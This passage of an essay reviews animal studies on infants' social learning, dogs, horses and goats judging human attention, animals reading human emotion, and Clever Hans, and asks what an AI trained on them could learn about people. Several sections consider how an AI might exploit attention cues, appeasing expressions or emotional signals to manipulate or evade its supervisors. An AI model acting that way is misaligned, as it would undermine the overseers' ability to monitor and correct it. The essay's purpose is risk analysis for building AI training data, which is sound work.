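The A-not-B results can be measured in bits, like the ManyDogs choices. Suppose someone knows the error rate in each of the three conditions but not which condition a given dog was in. Their uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and learning whether the dog made an error on one B trial reduces it by about 0.18 bits. The 108 searches at B therefore provide at most about 19 bits, if each search counts as separate evidence. That is slightly more than the ManyDogs choices provided, although there were far more of them.

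But these 19 bits describe which group the researchers put each dog in, so they would not help anyone predict a person. The infants' results are different because their searches are human behavior. An AI would learn even from a bare labeled table that 10-month-olds make more errors when an adult talks to them while hiding a toy. That is direct knowledge of humans, though it covers one age and one game.

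The text around the data goes much further. Topal and colleagues begin the abstract of their dog study with a sentence about 10-month-old infants. In a paper on dogs, Johnston (2022) writes that infants seem to expect adults to use eye contact and infant-directed speech to signal that they intend to teach, and that even newborns are highly attuned to such cues. *Do Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) Make Counterproductive Choices* (2012) cites in its introduction the finding that children copy pointless actions and make obvious errors when an adult uses these signals.

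Before describing their experiment, Hertel and colleagues outline how children learn from other people at different ages. Children start to imitate what adults do with objects at nine months. At two or three they treat the rules of a new game as binding and correct anyone who breaks them, and by four they choose to learn from people who are knowledgeable, familiar and reliable. The experiment involves dogs and two dishes of food, and a reader could not work out any of these facts about children from its results.

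These passages also appear in papers whose experiments have little to do with human teaching. *Social Interaction with an "Unidentified Moving Object" Elicits A-Not-B Error* (2016) is about dogs and a moving object, yet its first sentence is "Humans are adapted to efficiently acquire generalizable information through social learning." *Cats show an unexpected pattern of response to human ostensive cues* (Pongrácz and Onofer, 2020) also opens with a summary of natural pedagogy. None of Dobos and colleagues' hypotheses fully matched their results, but their discussion still explains how infants may take repeated hiding for teaching. An AI could learn the theory from any of these papers, regardless of the results.

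Natural pedagogy could be wrong, and a system that took it as settled would probably overrate the effect of an adult's signals on infants. A table of searches carries less of that risk because it makes no claim about causes. But the same papers also cite many separate findings about infants, which would remain useful if the theory failed. The introduction and discussion of a dog paper are therefore far more useful than its data table for predicting people in new situations.

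Most of these findings concern infants, so they are of limited use to an AI trying to manipulate its overseers, who are adults. But natural pedagogy also predicts that an adult who wants to teach something will first get the learner's attention and then pick out the parts that matter. Adults who train an AI by showing it examples may well do the same.

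## Attention: animals that judge whether a person is watching

Eye contact can show an animal that a message is meant for it, and it also shows that a person is watching. An animal that wants forbidden food, or food that only a person can hand over, does better if it can tell when that person is paying attention. Researchers test this ability by having people turn around, close their eyes or sit in the dark. These cues are few and simple, but they concern when people notice things, which is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant fear a system could exploit.

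### Forbidden food

In 2003, Josep Call and his colleagues forbade 12 dogs to take a visible piece of food. In each trial, the experimenter then either kept looking at the dog or left the room, turned her back, busied herself with something else or closed her eyes. The dogs took less food when she watched them, and they approached it less directly. Schwab and Huber (2006), in *Obey or not obey*, found the same sensitivity in a more domestic setting, where 16 dogs obeyed best while their owner watched them and less well when the owner read, watched television, turned away or left.

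Dogs might treat the sight of a person's eyes as a warning, without any idea of what she can see. In 2013, Juliane Kaminski's team tested this by forbidding the food in a dark room where one lamp could light the experimenter and another could light the food. Huber and Lonardo (2023), in *Canine perspective-taking*, a review of the field, give the results for the first 28 dogs:

| What the lamps lit | Trials in which dogs stole the food |
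|---|---|
| Neither | 83% |
| Only the experimenter | 66% |
| Only the food | 60% |
| Both | 41% |

National Geographic (2013) reported that dogs were four times as likely to steal in the dark, but these rates suggest about twice as likely.

The dogs stole food about as often when the lamp lit only the experimenter as when it lit only the food, but they waited longer when it lit only the food. This delay is the main evidence that they weren't just reacting to the sight of her, since lighting her alone should then have deterred them more. They weren't simply avoiding light either, because they took lit food faster than unlit food once she had left the room. A third experiment complicates this interpretation, because the general brightness of the room may have affected whether dogs stole, while light on the food affected only how long they waited.

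Dogs also take noise into account. Huber and Lonardo describe an experiment with 20 dogs in which forbidden food was in two containers that looked the same, but one rattled. When the experimenter looked away, every dog went to the silent container. When she was looking at them, only 40 percent did, presumably because being quiet doesn't help when she can already see them.

Bräuer, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, did not reproduce the basic effect of open and closed eyes. They enrolled 164 hunting dogs in Germany, Vanuatu, Mongolia, Madagascar and Peru, though not every dog completed every test. The owner put food on the floor, told the dog to leave it and sat down 1.5 meters away for up to a minute, with eyes open in one trial and closed in the other. Whether the owner's eyes were open made no detectable difference to how often dogs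 took the food.

The team blames its set-up, in which owners gave the command less consistently than a trained experimenter would. It also had to exclude dogs that ate the food before the owner sat down, and each remaining dog had only one trial of each type. So the result doesn't overturn the earlier ones, but it does suggest that dogs' response to closed eyes is easily lost when the person and place change.

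### Body, head and eyes

In *Attributing attention*, Proops and McComb (2010) let 36 horses choose between two people who might feed them, only one of whom was paying attention to the horse. The inattentive person turned her whole body away, turned only her head, or just closed her eyes. Nearly 80 percent of the horses chose the attentive person in these tests, according to The Horse's *Horses Read Human Body Cues, Researchers Say*.

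Young horses are worse at judging attention. In *The Responses of Young Domestic Horses to Human-Given Cues* (2013), Proops, Rayner and colleagues repeated the test with 22 horses under three years old. Most went to the person whose body faced them, but they did no better than chance when only the head or eyes differed. Proops and colleagues concluded that horses need years of experience with people to learn the head and eye cues.

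In *Human head orientation and eye visibility as indicators of attention for goats*, Nawroth and McElligott (2017) tested goats at a sanctuary in England where the animals meet people every day. When an experimenter called a goat and then turned his back, 10 of 12 goats walked around to his front. Given a choice of two people, goats preferred the one who faced them. Head direction alone did not affect their choice, but they avoided a person whose eyes were closed.

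| Animals | Chose the attentive person when the other turned her body | When the other turned only her head | When the other closed her eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young horses | 17 of 20 | 11 of 22 | 11 of 21 |
| Goats | 22 of 24 | 13 of 24 in a field, 16 of 30 in an arena | 21 of 30 |

The goats' result for closed eyes could easily be a fluke, because it only just reached statistical significance and was one of four comparisons in the same experiment. When one person covered her eyes with a small screen and the other covered her mouth, the goats showed no preference. Nawroth and McElligott suggest that a turned head means little to a goat, whose own eyes are on the sides of its head. *Humans and Goats* (2022), a review, notes that dwarf goats in earlier work anticipated food more eagerly when a person's head and body faced them, whether or not the person's eyes were open.

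Pigs have shown preferences similar to those of horses. Cats behave differently toward a caregiver who is paying attention, according to *Feline communication strategies when presented with an unsolvable task* (2021). Dogs can use cues from a person's body, head and eyes, depending on the situation. Body position is the most dependable cue across species, which is unsurprising, since it is also the easiest to see.

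### Dogs' faces

People's attention also changes dogs' facial expressions. In *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs*, Kaminski, Hynds and colleagues (2017) tied up 24 pet dogs, one at a time, 1 meter from an experimenter. She either faced the dog or turned her back, with food visible in her hands or with her hands empty. When she turned her back, she held her hands behind her so that the dog could still see any food. She stood still for two minutes, looked at a fixed point on the wall and ignored the dog.

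A trained coder counted the dogs' facial movements from video, using a system adapted from one for human faces. Dogs moved their faces more when the experimenter faced them, and food made no difference. Only two of the nine movements changed clearly when analyzed separately. The dogs raised their inner eyebrows about twice as often (an average rate of 0.121, against 0.056 when she turned away) and showed their tongues slightly more.

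Because food excites dogs but did not change their faces, Kaminski and colleagues argue that the movements may be attempts to communicate and not just signs of excitement. But they took no physiological measurements of the dogs, so they could not rule out that a human face is exciting too. *'Puppy Dog Eyes' Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication* (2021) disputes their interpretation and links the raised eyebrow to the dog's eye movements. If so, a dog may raise its eyebrows only because it is looking up at someone.

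### Seeing a mind or following a rule

Two explanations fit all these results. A dog may understand that a person with closed eyes cannot see the food, or it may only have learned that taking food goes badly when a person's open eyes are turned toward the dog. A pet has had years to learn such rules before it enters a laboratory.

In *Can your dog read your mind* (2011), Udell, Dorey and Wynne defend the role of learning. They found that wolves also respond to human attention under some conditions, so the ability does not depend on domestication, and that dogs do not respond equally to every sign of inattention. An animal that understood seeing should treat a covered face and a turned back the same way, whereas one that had learned from experience would do better with whichever it had met at home.

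Testing the other account requires people who behave identically but differ in what they can see. Huber and Lonardo think some experiments come close. In the "guesser–knower" task, one person sees where food is hidden and another does not, and then each points to a different container. The dog has not seen the hiding, so it should trust the person who did. In a 2014 study, 16 dogs followed the informed person in 73 percent of trials when the other had been out of the room, and in 64 percent when the other had covered her eyes while the informed person covered her cheeks. In a 2017 study, both people turned their heads the same way, but only one sat where she could see the food. Dogs still preferred her, although in only about 56 to 62 percent of trials in the harder conditions.

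Other experiments suggest that dogs have trouble imagining a view that differs from their own. In *Domestic dogs conceal auditory but not visual information from others* (2013), Bräuer, Keckeisen and colleagues put forbidden food in tunnels where dogs could not see the experimenter but she could see or hear them. Most dogs chose a silent approach over a noisy one, but they did not prefer an opaque tunnel to a transparent one. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) similarly reports that dogs did not prefer a treat hidden from the experimenter, though they took longer to steal when she was in the room. Terriers preferred the opaque barrier even when she was away, perhaps because breeders had selected them to hunt underground.

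*Canine perspective taking: Anticipating the behavior of an unseen human* (2025) reports a more positive result. Dogs explored a room where a woman sat chopping carrots in view of one plate but not another. Later, when they could hear the chopping but not see her, 28 of 36 dogs went first to the plate she could not have seen from her seat. Dogs that heard street noise instead had no such preference. The dogs that heard chopping may have worked out what she could see, or they may have connected the sound with her presence and tried to avoid seeing her.

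The evidence seems to favor something between the two accounts, in which dogs combine many learned cues flexibly but don't reliably work out what another can see without them. The dispute matters less to an AI builder than to psychologists, because a dog that steals food when a person's eyes close gets the food on either account. A learned rule about eyes would count as a model of humans even if the system had no concept of a mind.

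### A small amount of information on a sensitive subject

A forbidden-food test resembles the supervision of an AI because a person sets a rule, the animal has a reason to break it, and the person's attention varies. Dogs break the rule more often when the person isn't paying attention. These results look like some of the least welcome material a builder might include by accident.

However, there is very little of this information. If a horse picks the attentive person 80 percent of the time, each choice gives about 0.28 bits about which person was facing it. The 36 horses made 108 choices in the tests of body, head and eyes, which would come to about 30 bits. That is twice the estimate for the whole ManyDogs experiment, from a small fraction of the choices, but these bits only identify which person was told to look away. The useful content is a one-sentence rule that open eyes and a facing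 body go with attention.

A small amount of information can still be dangerous. A six-digit door code holds only about 20 bits, but it can let a burglar into a house. So a builder cannot dismiss these studies just because their data tables are small. The danger depends on whether the rule about eyes gives a system an advantage it would otherwise lack.

This research would probably teach an AI very little about being watched. A system that knows some optics and anatomy could work out that an animal with closed eyes cannot see. It could learn the rest from ordinary zoology, since many animals hide from predators or steal from rivals that are looking elsewhere. Nawroth and McElligott mention crows that flee sooner from a person who is looking at them, and Huber and Lonardo mention dogs that manipulate the attention of other dogs during play. Removing every experiment with a human in it would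 not remove the idea of being watched. The details would also transfer poorly to AI supervision, because people who supervise an AI mostly read its outputs and logs, and whether someone's back is turned does not indicate what a log records.

The experiments also don't measure whether the inattentive person notices anything. She adopts an inattentive posture, but she has planned the trial and knows exactly what the dog may do. In the 2026 study, a camera filmed every dog, including those that took food while the owner's eyes were closed, and the owner was not allowed to react in either condition. A system that copied the dogs' rule would mistake a staged lapse of attention for a real one. That mistake could help its supervisors, who might pretend to look away as a test.

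The prose of these papers also reveals more about people than their data do. Huber and Lonardo define a series of steps from following someone's gaze to understanding that she holds a false belief, and say that learning about others' mental states would help us "interpret, predict, and manipulate" their behavior. Neilands, Hassall and colleagues (2020), in *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food*, found that pictures of eyes did not slow dogs down any more than pictures of flowers did, but their abstract opens by claiming that such pictures reduce antisocial behavior in people.

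Kaminski and colleagues cite a finding that would interest a manipulator more: shelter dogs that more often raised their inner eyebrows found new homes sooner, possibly because the movement makes their eyes look larger and more like an infant's, or resembles human sadness. This is a correlation, so the eyebrows may not be the cause, but the movement may win people over without their knowing why.

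Bräuer and colleagues also measured what people notice. In a separate test, a dog saw an experimenter hide food in one of four containers, and its owner then had to find the food by watching the dog. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Owners chose correctly in 43 percent of trials in Peru, 56 percent in Germany and 82 percent in Vanuatu. The dogs behaved much alike in all five countries, so the difference seems to lie with the owners. Hunters in Vanuatu depend on their dogs to find wild pigs in dense forest, and Bräuer and colleagues think this has made the hunters better at reading dogs. If so, people become good at noticing the signals their work depends on, and an AI could apply that to its supervisors far more easily than a rule about closed eyes.

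## Emotion: human faces, voices and smells shown to horses, dogs and other animals

An experimenter can't repeat an angry expression as consistently as she can repeat a pointing gesture, and an animal might respond to her posture or breathing instead of her face. So researchers who study how animals read human emotion mostly photograph or record a person once, label the result "angry" or "happy", and present it to every animal. The human part of the experiment is then a file that anyone can copy and use without an animal.

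### Photographs of two men

In 2016, Amy Smith and her colleagues at the University of Sussex published what they described as the first evidence that horses spontaneously tell happy human faces from angry ones. They showed each of 28 horses one angry and one happy photograph while recording its heart rate (Smith, 2016, *Horses read human facial expressions of emotion*). The two tests were at least two months apart so that the horses would not get used to the procedure. The photographs showed two men the horses didn't know, and the experimenters could not see which picture they were displaying (Ford, 2016, *Horses can read human emotions, research shows*). The prints were A3 in size, and 21 of the horses were geldings (Horse & Hound, *Are you angry or happy?*).

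The horses tended to look at the angry face with the left eye, and their heart rates rose faster when they saw it. Information from the left eye goes to the right half of the brain, which in many species specializes in threats. Smith's team therefore took the left-eye preference as a sign that the horses saw the angry face as something bad.

Schmoll (2016), in *Can horses read emotional cues from human faces?*, re-analyzed the public data and disputed both results. The left-eye preference was statistically significant for angry faces and not for happy ones, but this does not show that the horses responded differently to the two. By the usual standard, a coin that lands heads 61 times in 100 is significantly biased and one that lands heads 59 times is not, but these results are too close to show that the coins differ. When Schmoll compared angry and happy faces directly, he found no significant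 difference in which eye the horses used first (p = 0.44) or in how long they used each eye (p = 0.14). The original paper had reported a similar comparison and result, but only in a figure caption. Overall, the horses favored the left eye for both faces. They may have found the test stressful, or they may have been looking toward the experimenter, who always stood at their left shoulder.

The heart-rate result was based on how long each horse's heart took to reach its fastest rate. This time was zero seconds for a horse named Jack and 0.4 seconds in two other trials with an angry face. At the average rate of about 39 beats a minute, a horse's heart beats once every 1.5 seconds, so it could hardly have responded to a picture that quickly. Three other heart-rate measures showed no effect of the man's expression.

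Smith, Proops and colleagues (2016), in *Horses give functionally relevant responses to human facial expressions of emotion*, conceded that the gaze results could not establish a difference between angry and happy faces. They then re-analyzed their heart-rate recordings, starting from the last beat before the picture fully faced the horse. The median time to peak heart rate was 14.7 seconds for angry faces and 29 seconds for happy ones, and the difference remained significant without Jack. They also compared the horses with 28 others that had seen scrambled pictures of horse faces. Those horses also had a handler on their left, but they showed no preference for either eye. Gaze differed significantly between the angry and scrambled pictures, but not between the happy and scrambled ones.

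The scrambled pictures address the objection about the handler but not the one about the comparison, because horses might react more to any human face than to a scrambled picture. The remaining evidence is one heart-rate measure out of four. The photographs also showed only two men, so the horses could have been responding to something peculiar to those photographs, such as a dark shadow under one man's frown.

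The same group next tested whether horses remember an expression. Proops, Grounds and colleagues (2018), in *Animals remember previous facial expressions that specific humans have exhibited*, showed horses an angry or happy photograph of one of two people. Several hours later, the horses met that person, who had a neutral expression and did not know which photograph the horses had seen. *Emotional Transfer in Human–Horse Interaction*, a review, reports that horses that had seen the angry photograph tended to look first with the left eye. Ford (2018), in *Horse lookin' at you kid*, reports that the effect did not appear when the horses met a different person.

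Amici (2018), in *Memories of emotional expressions in horses*, pointed out, much as Schmoll had, that the paper had no direct statistical comparison between horses that met the person in the photograph and horses that met a stranger, so it could not show that the horses remembered a particular individual. Amici also noted that the faces in the photographs were larger than life, which might make emotions easier to read than in a stable yard, and that heart rate during the meeting did not differ. Still, the person did not know what the horse had seen, so could not have caused the effect by behaving differently.

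Some experiments use a live performance instead of a picture. In *Social Referencing in the Domestic Horse*, 46 horses encountered an unfamiliar object while a person showed positive or negative emotion toward it. Horses in the positive group spent more time between the person and the object, and those in the negative group looked at the object more often. A live performance is closer than a picture to how a horse normally learns what a person feels, but it makes it harder to tell what the horses were responding to.

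### Half a face

People usually show their teeth when they smile, so a dog that picks out smiling faces might only be looking for a patch of white. Müller, Schmitt and colleagues (2015), in *Dogs Can Discriminate Emotional Expressions of Human Faces*, designed a task to rule this out. A touch screen showed each dog two photographs of the same woman, one happy and one angry. Some dogs had to touch the happy face with their nose, and others the angry one. Each dog saw either the upper half of the faces, with the eyes and brows, or the lower half, with the mouth. A correct touch produced a tone and a piece of dry food, while a wrong one produced a lower tone and a red screen for three seconds.

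To pass, a dog had to be correct in at least 23 of 30 trials in four out of five consecutive sessions. Müller and colleagues recruited 24 dogs. Eighteen completed enough training to be included in the analysis, and 11 of those passed. Of the seven that didn't, four left because their owners ran out of time.

The 11 successful dogs then saw new pictures mixed in with the familiar ones. They got food whichever new picture they touched, so they could not learn the right answer during the test. Converting the published estimates into percentages gives these results, where guessing would score 50 percent:

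| New picture | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The same half of a new face | 80% |
| The other half of a familiar face | 74% |
| The other half of a new face | 72% |
| The left half of a familiar face | 81% |

The hardest test used the half of a new face that the dog had not been trained on. A dog that had learned only from mouths had to pick out the happy eyes of a woman it had never seen. It could not rely on teeth or frown lines, because neither appears in both halves of the face.

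Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the dogs may have learned at home that certain eyes go with certain mouths, without knowing what either means. But dogs that had to touch angry faces learned more slowly, as though they first had to overcome a reluctance to approach them, which is some evidence that the faces meant something to the dogs.

Experience with people probably mattered. All the photographs were of white women, because nearly all the dogs' owners were women. The one dog with a male owner was correct in only 21 of its 40 test trials, the worst score in the group. One dog is weak evidence, but Barber, Randi and colleagues (2016), in *The Processing of Human Emotional Faces by Pet and Lab Dogs*, also found pronounced differences between how pets and laboratory dogs look at human faces. The sample was also unusual because 14 of the 18 dogs in the training analysis were Border Collies,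 a breed that works closely with people.

### Matching a face to a voice

If dogs recognize anger itself, they should connect an angry face with an angry voice. Albuquerque, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Dogs recognize dog and human emotions*, tested this with 17 pet dogs and no training. Two screens showed the same person, or the same dog, with a happy or playful expression on one and an angry or aggressive expression on the other. At the same time, a loudspeaker played a friendly or hostile voice or bark from that individual. The human voices spoke Brazilian Portuguese, so that familiar words could not help the dogs. Each trial lasted five seconds, and the researchers measured where the dog looked:

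congruence index = (C − I) / T

C is the time the dog spent looking at the face that matched the voice, I is the time it spent looking at the other face, and T is its total looking time, including any time spent looking at the center. An index of zero means no preference.

Dogs looked longer at the face whose expression matched the sound in 67 percent of 188 trials. The preference index averaged 0.26 for dog faces and 0.12 for human faces. A dog that looked at the two human faces for the full five seconds would score 0.12 by spending 2.8 seconds on the matching face and 2.2 on the other. The dogs showed no preference when the loudspeaker played neutral noise, so they were not simply drawn to one expression.

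Albuquerque and colleagues concluded that dogs have mental categories for positive and negative emotion, because the dogs had to connect what they saw with what they heard. The researchers consider earlier results, including the half-face experiment, compatible with dogs learning which visual features occur together. But a pet could also learn at home that harsh voices go with certain faces, without understanding what anger is. The human part of the experiment used the faces and voices of only one man and one woman, so the result may not apply to other people.

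Researchers have since used a wider range of emotions. In *Lateralized behavior and cardiac activity of dogs*, Siniscalchi, d'Ingeo and colleagues (2018) played dogs wordless human sounds expressing six basic emotions and found that the dogs mainly used the right half of the brain to process the clearly negative ones. The introduction to *Dog brain representations of human facial expressions*, a 2026 brain study, lists experiments in which dogs distinguished happy faces from angry, fearful, sad, disgusted and neutral ones. *Visual perception of emotion cues in dogs* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which dogs quickly looked away from threatening human faces. Dogs also avert their gaze from one another to avoid conflict, so they seem to be responding to the threat and not just to a visual pattern.

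A person who poses for a camera may exaggerate an expression and leave out the small movements that accompany a real feeling. A dog's success or failure with such pictures therefore does not prove whether it can tell when its owner is annoyed. *Dogs distinguish authentic human emotions without being empathic* (2024) tests how dogs respond to genuine human emotions instead.

### Goats, cats and the smell of fear

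Experiments on other domestic animals have produced broadly similar results. *Can Ponies (Equus Caballus) Distinguish Human Facial Expressions?* mentions goats that spent more time with a photograph of a happy person than with one of an angry person. *Human emotional odours influence horses' behaviour and physiology* (Jardat, Destrez and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on cats, which also seem to prefer positive human emotions and may connect faces with voices.

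Jardat and colleagues' own experiment used smell. Volunteers wore cotton pads under their arms while they watched 20 minutes of the horror film *Sinister* on one day and 20 minutes of comedy and musical clips on another. The researchers froze the pads and later stapled them inside a muzzle in front of a horse's nostrils. Horses can breathe only through the nose, as *The Challenge of Defining Laterality in Horses* notes, so they could not avoid the smell. Of 43 Welsh mares, 14 smelled pads from the horror film, 14 smelled pads from the cheerful clips and 15 smelled unused pads.

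The mares that smelled fear touched a motionless experimenter about 40 percent less often, startled more when an umbrella opened above their food, and looked more often at a strange object. Of the five behaviors the team measured, three differed between groups by the usual statistical standard and two narrowly missed it. The smell of joy had no more effect than a clean pad.

The physiological evidence was weaker. The fear group had a higher maximum heart rate only during the umbrella test, and the team discarded some horses' heart-rate data because of faulty readings. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, did not differ between the groups, but the sample was too small and variable to rule out a difference. Jardat and colleagues say the results still need independent confirmation.

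Other papers report similar findings. In an earlier experiment that Jardat and colleagues cite, dogs had higher heart rates and interacted less with a stranger after smelling sweat from frightened people. *Smell Is Emotion*, a review from December 2025, lists dogs, cats and horses among the animals that can detect emotional changes in human body odor.

The horse experiment also collected data about people. Each volunteer rated on a seven-point scale how afraid, happy, sad, angry, disgusted, surprised, calm, amused and neutral they felt. Among the 14 donors whose sweat the team used, the median score for positive feelings was 2.00 after the horror film and 5.67 after the cheerful clips. These scores are direct knowledge of humans, because they would help predict how someone else would react to the same films. But they exaggerate the typical reaction, because the researchers chose the donors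 who reported the strongest fear and joy.

### Pictures, references and responses

Müller and colleagues took their photographs from three collections that psychologists had built to study people: the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces, the Radboud Faces Database and the Amsterdam Dynamic Facial Expression Set. People in these collections pose a fixed list of emotions, and each picture or film is labeled with the emotion posed. The makers often check the labels by asking other people what emotion they see. Other teams find their own human models, as Albuquerque and colleagues did for both faces and voices.

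If a dataset includes the labeled pictures, an AI can learn to recognize emotions from them without any animal. Emotion classifiers, programs that name the emotion in a picture of a face, learn this way. Müller and colleagues trained dogs similarly. Each dog trained on 15 pairs of pictures, with feedback on every choice, and was then tested on pairs that the researchers had held back. A program could take the dog's place, with an error signal instead of food, and it would learn about faces only from the photographs. The same applies to labeled voices.

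Müller and colleagues used only 50 emotional photographs. Their dogs had spent years among people, but a program that started from nothing would probably need more pictures. An AI that had already learned to process images from pictures of animals would need fewer examples than such a program, and it could get more from the collections the photographs came from. It would then know something about humans directly, and its skill would carry over to new people to the extent that their real expressions resemble posed ones.

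A dataset may instead contain only a reference to the pictures. From the words "happy and angry faces from the Radboud Faces Database," an AI could learn that people have such expressions, but not what they look like. It could still find the pictures if it can search the internet or if its training data include the collection elsewhere. Müller and colleagues and Albuquerque and colleagues also printed example faces in their figures, so an AI trained on whole pages of their papers would see a few of the pictures, with labels.

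The public data may contain only the animals' responses. *Data from: Functionally relevant responses to human facial expressions of emotion in the domestic horse* (2016) is 71 kilobytes. *Data from: Dogs recognize dog and human emotions* (2015) is one 34-kilobyte spreadsheet, which leaves hardly any room for photographs or sound.

Such a table can contain a fair amount of information in the technical sense. The 11 dogs in Müller and colleagues' test made 440 choices with new pictures. By the calculation used for the ManyDogs animals, those choices carry nearly 100 bits, about seven times the estimate for the whole ManyDogs experiment. But those bits are only about which side of the screen a computer had randomly chosen for the happy face. If someone replaced "happy" and "angry" with "A" and "B," the table would show that dogs can tell A from B and learn more slowly when they have to touch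 B, but it would contain nothing about eyebrows or mouths.

With the original labels, an AI could infer a little more. From dogs' reluctance to touch angry faces, or a horse's faster heartbeat, it might infer that angry people tend to do unpleasant things to animals. Smith proposes a similar explanation, that horses may learn to associate angry people with rough handling. This indirect knowledge of humans might help an AI guess that anger can precede aggression, but it would not help it recognize an angry person. The AI could instead learn the link between threat and attack from animals that threaten one another.

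The papers' text includes claims about human emotion that no response table could supply. According to the introduction to the pony study, the angrier people look, the stronger they seem, which gives others a reason to avoid a conflict with them. Jardat and colleagues mention more than 40 studies in which human body odors influenced the emotions of people who smelled them. An AI could use either claim to influence people.

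The 2026 brain study starts from the assumption that basic facial expressions are universal among humans, but Müller and colleagues cite evidence that expressions of emotion vary across cultures. An AI that learned from posed photographs and accepted their labels would make the same assumption, and might misjudge people whose expressions differ from those in the photographs.

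## Unintended signals: Clever Hans and detection-dog handlers

People also make movements they don't know about, unlike the posed expressions in the emotion photographs and the scripted gestures in the pointing studies. An animal that watches closely can learn to use these movements. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, read words and recognize musical notes. His owner, Mr. von Osten, had taught him much as one teaches a child, and Hans answered by tapping a forefoot or moving his head. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made fraud seem unlikely. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate signals and found none.

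### Answers that nobody present knew

In *Clever Hans* (1911), the Berlin psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that solved the puzzle. He ran each test both when the questioner knew the answer and when he did not. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. The two men repeated the problem once they both knew the sum.

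| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans could not read, add or count. Pfungst alternated tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which he didn't, so a tired or sulky horse would have done badly at both. The control could fail if anyone else nearby knew the answer. Hans got four of 14 calendar questions right, and his keeper, who was standing by, turned out to know those four dates.

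Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. With them on, Hans got two of 35 tests right when he could not see the questioner and 89 percent of 56 tests right when he could, so the blinders themselves did not cause his errors. He never seemed to look at the cards or objects he was meant to read, but he strained at his reins to see the questioner.

### What the questioners were doing

After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little. Hans stopped about 0.3 seconds later.

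Two observers with stopwatches timed the movements, one watching the questioner's head and the other the horse's foot. The head nearly always moved first when the questioner was Pfungst or Schillings, a zoologist who often exhibited the horse. The timings were mixed for von Osten, whose movements were smaller.

Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Hans even tapped when Pfungst leaned forward without asking a question. The farther Pfungst leaned, the faster Hans tapped. Von Osten leaned farther forward when he expected a long answer, so Hans hurried through large numbers, which visitors had taken as a sign of intelligence.

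The questioners did not know they were giving signals. Pfungst himself gave them for some time and noticed his own only after seeing von Osten's. Some of the other questioners still doubted the explanation after he published it. Pfungst thought it very unlikely that von Osten was cheating, since Hans often failed in front of large crowds, when his owner most wanted him to succeed.

### A man in the horse's place

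The few men who questioned Hans might have picked up the small head movement from one another, and Pfungst had watched the other two before he tried questioning Hans. So he repeated the experiment in a laboratory and played the horse himself. Twenty-five people of various ages, nationalities and occupations, including children of five and six, took turns concentrating on a number while he tapped with his right hand, stopping when he thought he saw a signal. All but two made the head movement, and none worked out what he was looking for. With some people he could tell how they had divided the number in their heads, such as 12 into 5, 5 and 2.

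The direction of the movement depended on the person's posture. A bowed head jerked up, a head tilted to the right moved left, and a head tilted back usually came forward. Pfungst inferred that concentration tenses the muscles, and that when the count reaches the expected number, the tension drops and the head moves toward whatever position takes the least effort.

He measured the movements with levers that traced them on smoked paper and could register a tenth of a millimeter. Across 40 recordings of four people, the jerk averaged 1 millimeter and ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 millimeters. He estimated that von Osten's movements were at most 0.2 millimeters, about the thickness of two sheets of paper, although the wide brim of von Osten's hat made them look 50% larger.

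People also gave away thoughts other than numbers. Twelve people each chose among ideas such as "up," "left" and "no," and Pfungst identified the right one in 73 percent of 350 tests, while guessing would have been right at most a quarter of the time. In another test, each person thought of one of five sheets of paper on the floor, and he picked the right sheet 77 to 88 percent of the time from the position of the person's head and eyes. When they traded places, the others identified his choice 74 to 81 percent of the time, so the skill took little training.

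He could also change people's signals without their noticing. He had one man think of "left" or "right," and answered each "left" by raising his arm and each "right" by lowering it. At first the man's eyes moved left and right with his thoughts. After seven tests they nearly always moved up for "left" and down for "right," though the man didn't know he was moving them.

### The horse as a measuring instrument

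Hans's answers carried more mutual information than any dog's choices in the object-choice task. If the cards showed the numbers 1 to 10 equally often and his errors were evenly spread, a horse that is right 98 percent of the time would give about 3.1 bits per answer about the number the questioner has in mind. A perfect dog choosing between two cups can give only 1 bit per choice.

Those bits identify a number on a card, so they are as useless for predicting people elsewhere as the ManyDogs list of sides. But an AI could learn from the difference between the table's two columns alone that people reveal what they know without speaking. If it also had the results with blinders, it could learn that the signals are visible. Both sets of results contain direct knowledge of humans, even though neither includes head movements or their size in millimeters.

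Pfungst used the horse's reactions to discover something the person was doing, which is an unusual use for a table of animal responses. The person would have denied doing it, and the circus manager had missed it. Hans, who had no concept of number, was excellent at detecting the person's relief.

### Handlers who expected a scent

Detection dogs offer a possible modern parallel. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested 18 teams, each with a handler and a dog trained to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team made eight short searches, 144 in all, and no target scent was present in any of them. In some searches, the researchers falsely told the handler that a piece of paper marked the scent. In some, they had hidden sausage and tennis balls to interest the dog.

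Every alert was therefore false. Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs* quotes the researchers' finding that handlers reported more alerts at the marked places than at the sausage and tennis balls, so what handlers had been told influenced the alerts more than what interested the dogs. But the total number of alerts did not differ between the types of search, so the paper markers seem to have changed where the false alerts occurred, not how many there were. Intagliata's *Handlers' Beliefs Can Influence Bomb Dog Alerts* reports more false alarms when handlers believed there was something to find, but the unchanged total does not support that summary.

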